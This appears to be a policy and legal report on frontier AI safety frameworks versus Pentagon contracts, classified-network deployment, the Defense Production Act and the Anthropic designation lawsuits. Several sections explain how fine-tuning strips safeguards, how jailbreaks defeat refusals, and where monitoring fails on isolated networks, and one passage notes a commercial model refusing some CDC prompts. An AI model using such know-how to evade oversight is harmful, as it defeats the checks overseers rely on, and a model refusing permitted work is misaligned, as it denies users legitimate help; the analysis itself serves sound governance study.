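A request to switch off the filter that stops a model from helping with major cyberattacks would be different if Google had approved the deployment because of that filter. Switching it off would undo Google's reasons for accepting the risk. But the framework requires approval before deployment, and the request might come months later. Google has no express rule that a customer's request for weaker filters must go back to the people who approved the model, and no published contract term requires the Pentagon to wait while they decide.

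Critics quoted by ClearanceJobs described safety under the clause as "a variable dial rather than a fixed standard", and the guardrails as public relations. The first criticism is less damaging than it sounds, because Google's framework already allows safeguards to vary with the customer and the size of the deployment. However, the reported clause would let the government start an adjustment and require Google to help, where Google could otherwise decline.

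### xAI and the other suppliers

Even less is public about the remaining agreements. In her letter, Warren refers to a February 2026 deal to use xAI's Grok in classified systems, and asks how its terms differ from the eight agreements announced on 1 May. The Pentagon described the May agreements as allowing "lawful operational use". *Pentagon Makes Deals With A.I. Companies to Expand Classified Work* (Barnes and Frenkel, 2026) reported the standard as "any lawful use". The two phrases may mean the same thing, but "operational" could narrow the permission, and only the contracts would show whether it does.

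The documents The Intercept has received on xAI and Google contain no section on system oversight like OpenAI's. This is only weak evidence that the two companies have no such terms, because The Intercept is still waiting for the documents on their classified deployments.

| Supplier | Permitted use | Control of safeguards | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (February 2026) | "All lawful purposes", with limits mostly tied to existing rules | OpenAI claims full discretion | Published clauses on use; a company statement on safeguards |
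| Google (April 2026) | "Any lawful government purpose" | Google must help adjust settings and filters on request | Press reports |
| xAI and the five other suppliers (May 2026) | "Lawful operational use" or "any lawful use" | Unknown | An official announcement for the first phrase; a press report for the second |

### The June 2026 memorandum

A month after those agreements, the president told national-security agencies to use contract clauses "or other means" to ensure that no company can block the use of a system the military depends on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The requirement is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* dates to 6 June.

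A clause like this could conflict with ordinary safety work. Suppose OpenAI discovers a new way to trick its model into writing destructive malware and wants to tighten the classifier on a classified network. The tighter classifier will also block some legitimate requests, so an agency could call the change a material modification, or even a degradation. OpenAI would then need the agency's approval for a step that its own framework might require, and its claim to full discretion would be hard to maintain.

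The memorandum is an instruction to agencies, so it does not by itself change signed contracts. No public text shows whether the Pentagon has added such a clause to the existing agreements. Suppliers still have a reason to accept one, because the memorandum requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, including subcontractors. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year.

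The president also ordered agencies to test the AI they adopt and make sure it is reliable and controllable. These tests could catch some of the same faults as a developer's tests, but the memorandum does not mention the developers' frameworks or require agencies to meet the thresholds in them.

### Which document prevails

If a contract and a framework conflict, the contract will usually prevail. Both parties have agreed to it, neither can normally change it alone, and a party that breaks it risks termination and a claim for damages. A voluntary framework is a promise to the public that the developer can rewrite, and the Pentagon never agreed to it. A company that breaks its framework to honour a contract mainly risks its reputation, unless a law such as California's SB 53 gives the framework legal force.

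In practice, the contracts and the frameworks would often not conflict, because the frameworks leave so much to judgement. Suppose a Gemini model is above Google's cyber threshold and a military unit asks Google to turn off the hacking filter. Google's lawyers would first ask whether "assist in adjusting" includes removal. If it did, the governance function could review the deployment again and might accept the risk because the users are few and vetted, in which case the framework would allow what the contract required. Only if the reviewers found the risk unacceptable would Google have to choose between refusing, which might breach the contract, and complying, which would break its own published rule.

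A framework has more influence before anyone signs the contract, because the developer can still refuse terms that would prevent it from following the framework, or write the framework's rules into the contract. For example, the contract could adopt a named version of the framework, require the developer's safety approval before each new model is delivered, or reserve the developer's right to keep and update specific safeguards.

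OpenAI's agreement already applies the first technique to a government document by citing a dated edition of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. A clause could cite version 2 of the Preparedness Framework in the same way. The Pentagon would probably accept a fixed version more readily than one that OpenAI could change at will. But a fixed version goes out of date, and OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework.

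The Pentagon is willing to set contract terms on how a model behaves. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes templates from October that help contracting staff enforce the administration's rules on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Vendors must document that their language models comply, and each part of the department can adapt the wording to the risk of a purchase. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has had its own AI contract language in effect since 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). A contracting officer could request the results of a developer's tests for dangerous capabilities through similar paperwork, although the Pentagon templates, as Harper describes them, concern truthfulness and neutrality.

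No known public contract or company statement makes a safety framework a term of a Pentagon deal. OpenAI's claim that it controls its safety stack comes closest, but that control would not oblige it to keep the safeguards its framework requires. If OpenAI has full discretion, it could use that discretion to remove a filter.

Anthropic's earlier agreement with the Pentagon excluded mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which shows that a developer can get its own restrictions into a Pentagon contract. The Pentagon later insisted on removing those limits. A safety framework written into a contract would face the same pressure whenever the parties renegotiated. The listed end date for OpenAI's prototype award is 15 June 2027.

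## Whether safeguards can work on classified networks

A developer can do much of what its framework requires before handing a model over to a classified network, by testing the model, training it to refuse dangerous requests and planning for misuse. After the handover, someone still has to block requests, read alerts and fix weaknesses. Whether the developer can do this depends on who operates the software around the model. Anthropic has told two courts that it can do none of these later tasks for Claude at the Pentagon, while OpenAI says it can do them for its own models.

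### Three ways to supply a model

A developer can run its model as a cloud service inside the classified network. Each request then passes through the developer's own software, so the developer can add or change a classifier without changing the model. This work requires staff with security clearances, because the developer's ordinary engineers can't connect to the servers.

A developer can also give the model to a partner, such as a cloud company or defence contractor, which hosts it for the agency. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov through partners' platforms since March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

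An agency can also install a model's weights on its own machines. OpenAI's agreement to put a reasoning model on a Los Alamos supercomputer appears to be an example, although OpenAI may still run some of the software there. An agency that holds the weights could retrain the model or remove its filters. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic warned that safeguards might be impossible to defend once a developer releases the weights, because fine-tuning removes them so easily. Anthropic was writing about untrusted users, but anyone who has the weights can use the same technique.

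### Safeguards that travel with the model

Trained refusals are part of the model's weights, so they stay with the model on a classified network and need no connection to the developer. They are weak on their own. When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, it wrote that widely known jailbreaks (prompts that get around refusals) worked on most AI models without classifiers. Anthropic also designed Claude Gov to refuse less than other Claude models.

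A developer can supply classifiers with the model. They will run on an isolated network as long as the host gives them computing power and leaves them on. But someone with access to the network has to read the classifiers' alerts, suspend accounts and install new versions.

Claude Gov has a limited monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but the monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The Pentagon or its contractors may be reading the scores instead, but the court order does not establish whether anyone is.

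### What Anthropic can see and change

The best evidence comes from Anthropic's lawsuits over the Pentagon's "supply-chain risk" label. The government argued that Anthropic might sabotage Claude during a war. *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026) quotes a declaration of 20 March in which Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, said in reply that the company had never been able to stop Claude working, alter it or shut off access. In April the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit asked both sides whether and how Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery.

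Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), which draws on sworn declarations, gave a detailed answer. Anthropic can influence a model only before the Pentagon puts it into operation. After that, the company:

- cannot see how the department uses the model
- "cannot operate or access any classifiers, probes, or other runtime monitoring systems"
- has no back door or remote kill switch, and its staff cannot log in to change or disable the model
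- cannot send the model changes that the department has not approved

The Pentagon's chief negotiator, Emil Michael, submitted a declaration that listed ways Anthropic could still affect its models after delivery and mentioned Anthropic engineers with clearances. Anthropic replied that only the department can give those engineers access, and that it oversees their work. By August the government had backed away from the claim of a back door, and the California court treated Anthropic's lack of access as undisputed.

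Anthropic's claim that it cannot interfere with a military operation is unusually well supported for a classified deployment. The company had an obvious interest in making that claim, but the Pentagon, which controls these systems and had every reason to contradict it, produced no evidence that did. The claim was a good defence against the charge of sabotage, but it is a problem for a safety framework, because it means Anthropic also cannot stop an agency employee from asking Claude how to grow a pathogen.

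### What OpenAI says it controls

OpenAI says that under its February 2026 agreement it runs the safety stack itself, in the cloud. The company says this lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines on surveillance, autonomous weapons and automated decisions. Safety and alignment researchers with clearances help improve the system over time. OpenAI adds that it at first stayed out of classified work because its safeguards weren't ready.

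If the description is accurate, OpenAI has classifiers it can update and staff who can look at the system, which is most of what Anthropic lacks. OpenAI also claims that other labs have reduced their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. That is roughly right for Claude Gov, though the model still has some trained refusals. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called Claude Gov's usage policy "a purely contractual limit".

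OpenAI has not said whether its staff can read prompts, whether the Pentagon must approve a new classifier, or whether a researcher "in the loop" can stop a request or only give advice. Its claim about verification covers its red lines, not the thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. The difference matters because a classifier built to detect domestic surveillance may not detect a question about nerve agents. OpenAI says the stack also includes other principles but does not name them.

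In a leaked internal memo quoted in the court order, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". OpenAI, a rival, had just announced a Pentagon deal, hours after his own company's deal had collapsed. The order quotes no technical reasons for his view.

OpenAI accepts limited visibility in its national-security principles. This is compatible with the February statement if staff inside the network can see things the rest of the company cannot. Verification would then depend on a few people who might not be allowed to tell their colleagues what they found. A researcher who discovered a new jailbreak on a secret system could struggle to describe it to the team that retrains the classifier.

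### The seven parts of the ASL-3 standard

The standard in version 2.2, which Anthropic has since replaced, is still a useful checklist because each of its seven parts depends on something specific from the network. The table shows who could provide each of these under each arrangement.

| Part | What it needs | Developer's cloud service | Partner's platform | Government machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
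| Threat modelling | Knowledge of the users and their work | Developer | Developer at first; later revisions need information from the agency | As for a partner's platform |
| Layered defence | Refusals and live classifiers | Developer | Partner must run the classifiers | Agency must run the classifiers |
| Red-teaming | Skilled attackers and a faithful copy of the system | Developer, with or without the agency | Developer before delivery, government afterwards | As for a partner's platform, but the agency may alter the model |
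| Rapid repair | News of attacks and quick updates | Developer, if the agency allows quick updates | Developer writes the fix; partner installs it | Developer writes the fix; agency installs it |
| Monitoring | Logs and people cleared to read them | Developer's cleared staff or the agency | Partner or agency | Agency |
| Trusted users | Vetting and control of accounts | Agency vets; developer may be able to block accounts | Agency, perhaps with the partner | Agency |
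| Third-party environments | Knowledge of the host's set-up | Developer largely has it | Partner must confirm it | Agency must confirm it |

Threat modelling is mostly desk work that a developer can do anywhere. But the relevant attacker on a classified network is an insider, so the developer needs to know roughly who the users are and what tools the model can access. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also required the company to revise its threat models over time, which is hard if it never learns how people use the model.

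Layered defence requires several barriers, each of which might catch what another misses. A classified network does not prevent the use of the barriers that Anthropic uses on its commercial service. Claude Gov lacks a blocking layer because of how Anthropic and its customers set it up.

**Red-teaming** can take place on an unclassified copy before delivery, provided the copy has the same safeguards as the system the agency will use. A public bug bounty is impossible on the classified network itself. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new Claude model before approving it, using prompts that imitate real tasks. Anthropic does not perform or supervise these tests. They may include attempts to break the safeguards, but a tester checking whether the model is useful could easily count a refusal as a fault.

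Classified networks hinder **rapid repair** most. Anthropic tested the method on about 16,000 prompts that people had written to attack an early classifier. It trained a new version on machine-written variations of the earlier attacks, and the success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, although deploying it could take days. Anthropic relied on this speed when it estimated that effective public jailbreaks would be available for no more than about one day in every five to ten.

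On an isolated network, the developer may never learn of a jailbreak, and it cannot install a fix itself. Isolation doesn't keep jailbreaks out, since an employee can read about one at home and type it in at work. Refusals take even longer to repair than classifiers because Anthropic cannot patch a deployed Claude model like ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, which then goes through the government's tests. The president's June memorandum, which directs agencies to insist on approving material changes, could slow repairs further.

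**Monitoring** can be practical without a live connection to the developer. Anthropic assumed that an amateur would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a weapon, so an agency that reviewed its logs every week could catch much of this activity. The prompts may be secret, but a monthly count of those with high risk scores might not be. Anthropic does not currently receive the scores, but if the Pentagon gave it the monthly count, it would have some of the evidence that version 2.2 called for, namely results, chosen in advance, that would show whether risk was staying within the accepted range.

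Limiting access to trusted users is the easiest safeguard to provide, since the agency already vets its staff and can remove their access. It is harder to establish whether vetting and access control can replace the missing safeguards.

By May 2025, Anthropic had written a document on third-party environments but kept it internal, citing confidentiality. The company also promised to keep an inventory of where its models ran and to assess whether it could still provide live classifiers, access controls, offline monitoring and rapid response in each place. For a Claude Gov model under ASL-3, an accurate inventory would have shown that Anthropic itself could provide few of these safeguards after delivery.

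A partner or a cleared engineer could check the safeguards with little effort by running test prompts like those Anthropic uses on its commercial channels and reporting only how many the system blocked. This would reveal nothing about the agency's work, but it only makes sense where the host has agreed to run classifiers.

### Taking a model back

Anthropic promised in version 2.2 that if it could not provide the ASL-3 safeguards a model needed, it would find temporary measures that gave the same assurance. Its examples were blocking some answers, switching to a weaker model for dangerous subjects, and making automated monitoring more sensitive. If these measures failed, Anthropic would withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one.

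According to its account in court, Anthropic could not have done any of this alone at the Pentagon. It could have asked the department or its contractor to act, or declined to supply the next model. The Sonnet 4.5 version of Claude Gov, which fell under ASL-3, was probably in use while that promise was in effect.

OpenAI should be in a better position if it really operates the service, because an operator can normally switch a service off. But the right it mentions is to terminate the contract if the government breaks its terms, and the government would not be in breach just because OpenAI discovered that a model was more dangerous than it had thought. In its national-security principles, OpenAI also plans to help agencies build tools that make "deactivation" practical, which gives the customer control over switching the model off.

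A developer that cannot recall a model has to be more careful about supplying it. In *OpenAI for Countries: Our Approach to Security*, which covers its partnerships with foreign governments, OpenAI accepts that some models may pose risks under the Preparedness Framework that are "incompatible with certain deployment environments", and promises a risk evaluation before each deployment of a new model. The same reasoning applies to a classified American network. If the case for releasing a model rests on OpenAI's ability to monitor it, OpenAI should not supply that model where no one will monitor it.

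### Risks that isolation reduces

Classified networks also remove some of the dangers that these safeguards address. Clearances and network isolation largely rule out the scenario that worried Anthropic most in 2025, in which a stranger uses a public jailbreak to get weeks of help with a weapon. The agency can also log what its staff do, investigate them and punish them, whereas an AI company can do little more than close an account and call the police.

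Isolation also helps to protect the weights. Version 2.2 gave storage on a "single-purpose, isolated network" as an example of a temporary security measure. The ASL-3 security standard was not designed to stop state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic, whereas classified networks exist largely to keep foreign intelligence services out. But each new copy of the weights is another that could be stolen, and a copy inside a military system is an attractive target.

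Isolation helps much less against a misaligned model, which may have access to sensitive systems inside the network, and does not help at all when the agency itself wants the dangerous capability.

Safeguards are easiest to keep running in Case A, where an agency buys a standard model through a government cloud, but they can interfere with the agency's work. In 2025, for example, the ordinary commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic learned of the problem and worked with its partners and the government to adapt the model's use to the agency's mission. In Case B, where a retrained model runs on a classified network, Anthropic would have had to make that change before delivery or wait for the next model.

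In Case C, an intelligence agency gets an unreleased model without its cyber or biology safeguards, which leaves monitoring and withdrawal as the main protections. Both depend on access that Anthropic does not have at the Pentagon. Anthropic's usage terms might not forbid the hacking either. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the version that applied to the Pentagon's work in January 2026 already permitted offensive cyber operations.

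## Commitments to pause or withhold a model when a government demands it

Developers have promised to hold back models they cannot make safe, but none of the three main frameworks covers a government order to hand one over. The US government came close to issuing one in February 2026, when it threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry. That dispute was about usage terms rather than a dangerous model, but the threats and the court rulings that followed are the best available guide to what would happen if a developer paused and a government objected.

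### What developers have promised

The broadest promise is in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which date from the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Signatories agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from its home government where appropriate. The commitments give governments no other role in deciding whether to withhold a model.

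Version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) helped Anthropic meet the Seoul commitments. Anthropic promised to withdraw a model if temporary measures could not make up for missing safeguards, and to delete the weights if the problem was security. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough. However, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones, as long as it acknowledged the danger and pressed the US government to regulate.

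Version 3 replaced these promises with commitments that depend much more on what competitors do. OpenAI's rule for Critical models is stricter, but the company paused only part of its work on Astra under that rule.

The frameworks treat legal constraints mainly as a reason to publish less. Their procedures for approving a deployment assume that the company is free to refuse, so an order to deliver would affect each framework differently:

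- **Anthropic.** Under version 3.4, obeying might not break any promise, provided the company kept its ASL-3 protections in place or could treat the agency as a trusted user.
- **OpenAI.** An order to supply a Critical model before its safeguards were ready would force the company to break either the order or its own rule.
- **Google DeepMind.** Its governance function must find the remaining risk acceptable before an external deployment. An order would leave that body with little to decide.

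None of the three companies promises in its framework to challenge such an order in court or to tell the public that it has received one.

### How the dispute with the Pentagon unfolded

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the GenAI.mil platform. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon told the company to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two from its usage policy, which barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei and the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, then exchanged draft contract language by email for three months.

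In the emails, Amodei cited unreliable weapons and outdated surveillance law as reasons for the limits, as he later did in public. He also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He said the limits reflected a judgement about how the models fail, not about how the military should conduct operations, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

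The Pentagon's main argument was that the law should limit military operations, not a supplier's terms. Michael also complained that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic had expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. His other complaint was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Media reports in the court record connect that episode to the capture of Venezuela's president in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the executive's questioning made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation, and Michael did not identify any step the company had taken to stop it.

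On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. Alternatively, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions.

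Version 3.0 of the RSP took effect on the day of that meeting. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon asked for the change or that Anthropic made it in response, though the timing has led to speculation. Anthropic cited competition between developers as a reason for the change. The two restrictions in dispute were never part of the RSP.

Amodei refused the demand on 26 February. He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Anthropic was a security risk and the other that Claude was essential to national security. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company.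 According to Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped the threat to use the Defense Production Act.

Even so, the government wanted to keep using Claude during the phase-out, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful in that period. Amodei, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, promised to supply the models at nominal cost, with support from the company's engineers, for as long as the transition required. If Anthropic had discovered in those months that a model was too dangerous to leave in service, it would have had to choose between its safety judgement and a presidential demand for continued supply, and the RSP had no rule for which should come first.

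Anthropic received the formal designation on 4 March. That morning, Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract, writing "I think we are very close here". They did not reach a deal. OpenAI, which had just signed its own agreement, told the government that it opposed the designation and asked it to offer every AI company the same terms.

### Why two courts reached opposite results

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The older law, Section 3252, lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier because an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national-security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines risk more broadly. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review decisions under that Act.

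On 26 March the court in California suspended the president's ban, Hegseth's order and the Section 3252 designation. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges gave more weight to the Pentagon's need for AI during an active conflict than to the "financial harm to a single private company".

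On 27 August, the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by punishing the company for criticising it in public. Michael had written in his memo that the risk was growing because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The court also thought the government's conduct did not fit a real fear of sabotage. The Pentagon had cleared Anthropic for top-secret work while the two restrictions were in force, had considered declaring the company essential under the Defense Production Act, and had continued negotiating after the designation. By the time of the ruling, the government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

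On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Under the 2018 Act, a supply-chain risk includes the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority accepted that Anthropic probably had "noble intentions" but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had argued that it could not alter a model after delivery. The majority answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber".

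The two courts also disagreed about why the government acted. The D.C. Circuit agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. The California court had more direct evidence for its view, because both Hegseth's announcement and Michael's memo attacked Anthropic's public stance. But even that court accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own AI supplier. A developer that refuses to deliver a model can therefore expect to lose the business, though the protection for speech limits what else the government may do to it.

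Judge Henderson, who dissented in Washington, read "manipulate" as requiring deliberate subversion and deception. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

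The court had not announced a decision on that request by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably rehear the case. He noted that the full court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. At the end of November 2026, the Pentagon could still exclude Claude under the 2018 Act but not under Section 3252, and either result could change on appeal.

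### What the Defense Production Act can compel

Hegseth never issued an order under the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether the Act could force an AI company to change its product or its terms. The most detailed analysis is Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026). Rozenshtein is a law professor who later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, but he thinks some of the government's arguments are strong.

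The president can require a company to fill a defence order for an existing product before its other orders. For an AI developer, this would mean giving the government priority access to its computing capacity while selling it the same service it sells to other customers. Agencies use this power regularly, including for software, and its legality is well established.

The Act also lets the president make a company accept a contract, and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary. The government used this allocation power to ration metals in the Korean War but has rarely used it since. Hegseth's demand probably belonged in this category, as a demand for an existing product on new terms. The Pentagon could argue that Claude without the two restrictions is the same model with the same weights, sold under a different contract. Anthropic could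 reply that the restrictions are part of the service and that it sells no one an unrestricted version.

Under the regulations, a company may normally reject an order from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, or an order for an item it does not supply. But the Commerce Department can override both exceptions. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government.

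**A new or altered product.** Some federal agencies believe the Act lets them make companies accept contracts for things they do not ordinarily make. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, argues that Congress would have had to grant such a power clearly, and did not. The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine supports Baker, because it makes courts sceptical when an agency claims a vast power based on ambiguous wording. The doctrine helps a company less here than in many cases, because Congress plainly meant the Act to let the government direct parts of the economy.

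An order to train the safety behaviour out of Claude would be the hardest for the government to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could still point to the text of the Defense Production Act, which defines services to include developing critical technology. The nearest comparison is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. One judge refused, reasoning that Congress had chosen not to grant that authority. The FBI had relied on a much vaguer law, so the government would start from a stronger position under the Act.

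An order to retrain a model also raises the most serious free-speech objection. If a developer's training choices are editorial decisions, like a newspaper's choice of what to print, the order would force the developer to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends. The objection is much weaker against an order to sell an existing model, because the developer would not have to make new choices about what the model says.

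Because refusing is a crime, a company that received an order would probably comply under protest and, within days, ask a court to suspend it. Anthropic has told the courts that it cannot withdraw a model from the Pentagon's systems after delivery, so a company that complied first and won a ruling a month later might not get the weights back.

The government may not need to use the Defense Production Act (DPA), because, as Baker observes, the possibility of its use can be enough to get a company's agreement. Most of the Act's powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, which describes a bill to extend them for five years. The government's ability to issue an order after that date depends on whether Congress renewed them. When the Act lapsed in 2025, the law firm Haynes Boone advised that agencies could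 not issue new priority contracts until Congress reauthorised it, though they could arguably place new orders under existing priority contracts.

### Whether an order could override a pause

The strength of an order would depend largely on how finished the model was and who already had access to it. The table applies Rozenshtein's distinctions to models that a developer has held back for safety reasons. The ratings are estimates because no court has ruled on any of these situations.

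| What the developer has withheld | The government's best argument | The developer's best argument | Strength of an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model it has stopped selling | It is an existing product that agencies have already used | The company no longer supplies it | Fairly strong |
| A finished model that only selected partners use | The company already supplies it to someone | The agency does not meet the terms of access | Fairly strong |
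| A finished model that only its own staff use | The model exists and needs no further work | No customer can get it | Uncertain |
| A released model, but with the trained refusals removed | Retraining counts as developing critical technology | It is a new product, and training is protected expression | Weak |
| A model whose training it has paused | Training counts as developing critical technology | The product does not exist yet | Weak |

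In Case A, where an agency buys a standard model through a government cloud, the Act gives the government clear power to have its order filled before other customers' orders. If the developer had paused sales over a newly discovered danger, the government could argue that the product still existed and only its availability had changed. An order for Case B, a version retrained to refuse less, would have a much weaker legal basis unless the developer had already made such a version. Anthropic already has Claude Gov, so it would struggle to argue that it does not make such models.

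Case C is an unreleased model above a danger threshold, with its safeguards off. Mythos Preview shows how a limited release could weaken a developer's position. While only Anthropic's staff had the model, the company could have argued that it was not a product. Once about 40 organisations were using it, the government could have called it an existing product with a restricted list of customers.

Trusted-access programmes, which developers create to limit access, could similarly help the government to demand a model without its safeguards. A developer can switch off a classifier without retraining the model, but it could still argue that it sells the model and its classifiers as one service. That argument is hard to make if the developer already supplies an unfiltered version to vetted customers, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5.

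The developer's safety findings would not be a strong legal defence on their own. The Act has no exception for a company that considers its own product too dangerous, and a voluntary framework cannot create one. Another section protects companies from damages and penalties for actions they take to comply with an order, which would weaken the argument that delivering the model might expose them to claims from others. The findings could still persuade officials, who would have good reason to wait if told that a model might sabotage its own users.

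The D.C. Circuit's ruling also lets the government exclude a company that pauses. A developer that withdraws a model from a military network, or trains the next version to refuse more, is changing what its product will do, and the majority held that the motive does not matter. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the judges' concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". A published promise to withdraw dangerous models could look like evidence of that risk. The argument applies less well if the developer never supplied the model, because the Pentagon would have no product whose function the company could deny.

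Exclusion can make a pause very expensive, though it does not give the government the model. Anthropic said its designations had cost it billions of dollars in lost business. A smaller company, or one that depended on military work, might give in before a court ruled. The reasoning could also apply to any developer. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, a description that fits Anthropic's competitors equally well.

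### When a government wants a model kept from others

Governments can also ask a developer to withhold a model from other people. Such a request doesn't conflict with the frameworks, because none of them requires a developer to release anything. In June 2026 the administration went further than asking and barred foreign users from Anthropic's newest model for two weeks.

Reports that the White House opposed giving Mythos Preview to more organisations are harder to confirm. The California court describes the government's dealings with Anthropic over the model as cooperative. The company briefed senior officials before it gave anyone outside access to Mythos, and talks at the White House on 17 April were "productive and constructive". The court's account of those talks includes no request to limit the number of partners. Anthropic later extended Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive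 use of the model, to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. If officials did object, they did not stop the expansion, although they may have delayed it or influenced who could join.

The allocation power in the Defense Production Act might support a compulsory restriction, since presidents have used it to divide scarce goods between military and civilian buyers. An order reserving a developer's computing capacity for defence work would resemble those uses. Forbidding a company to sell a model when it had enough capacity to serve everyone would depart further from them. Export controls, which limit transfers of sensitive technology to foreigners, are a more natural basis for a ban on foreign users, but they would not normally stop sales to Americans in the United States.

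A restriction of this kind can serve the same purpose as a pause. If a model can break into most computer systems, keeping it from the public for some months gives software companies time to fix the flaws in their products. But the restriction may also keep the model from foreign testers, such as the UK AI Security Institute, and from defenders who need it. The agency requesting it may want to exploit those flaws itself before anyone fixes them.

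It could also reduce what Anthropic has to publish, since the RSP probably does not require a Risk Report on a model that officials have reserved for an intelligence agency.

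## National-security exclusions in frontier AI laws

California now requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and New York will do the same from January 2027. The European Union imposes similar duties on developers of the most capable models. A developer that breaks its own framework can therefore face a fine. Each of these laws excludes some military and security risks or uses, but none exempts a company just because its customer is an army or an intelligence agency.

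### What California leaves out

Governor Gavin Newsom approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the copy of the act in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the main duties fall on developers that have trained a "frontier model" and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including revenue from affiliated companies. A frontier model is one whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations. Because the threshold measures only computing power, a company has no duties for a dangerous model trained with fewer operations. The operations used to train the original model count toward the total for a retrained government version, so retraining cannot take a model out of scope.

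The framework must describe how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
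- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evade the control of its developer or user

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". A September 2025 California Assembly committee analysis lists this exemption among several that legislators added by amendment. States have little constitutional power to regulate federal agencies, so the amendment may have been partly a precaution.

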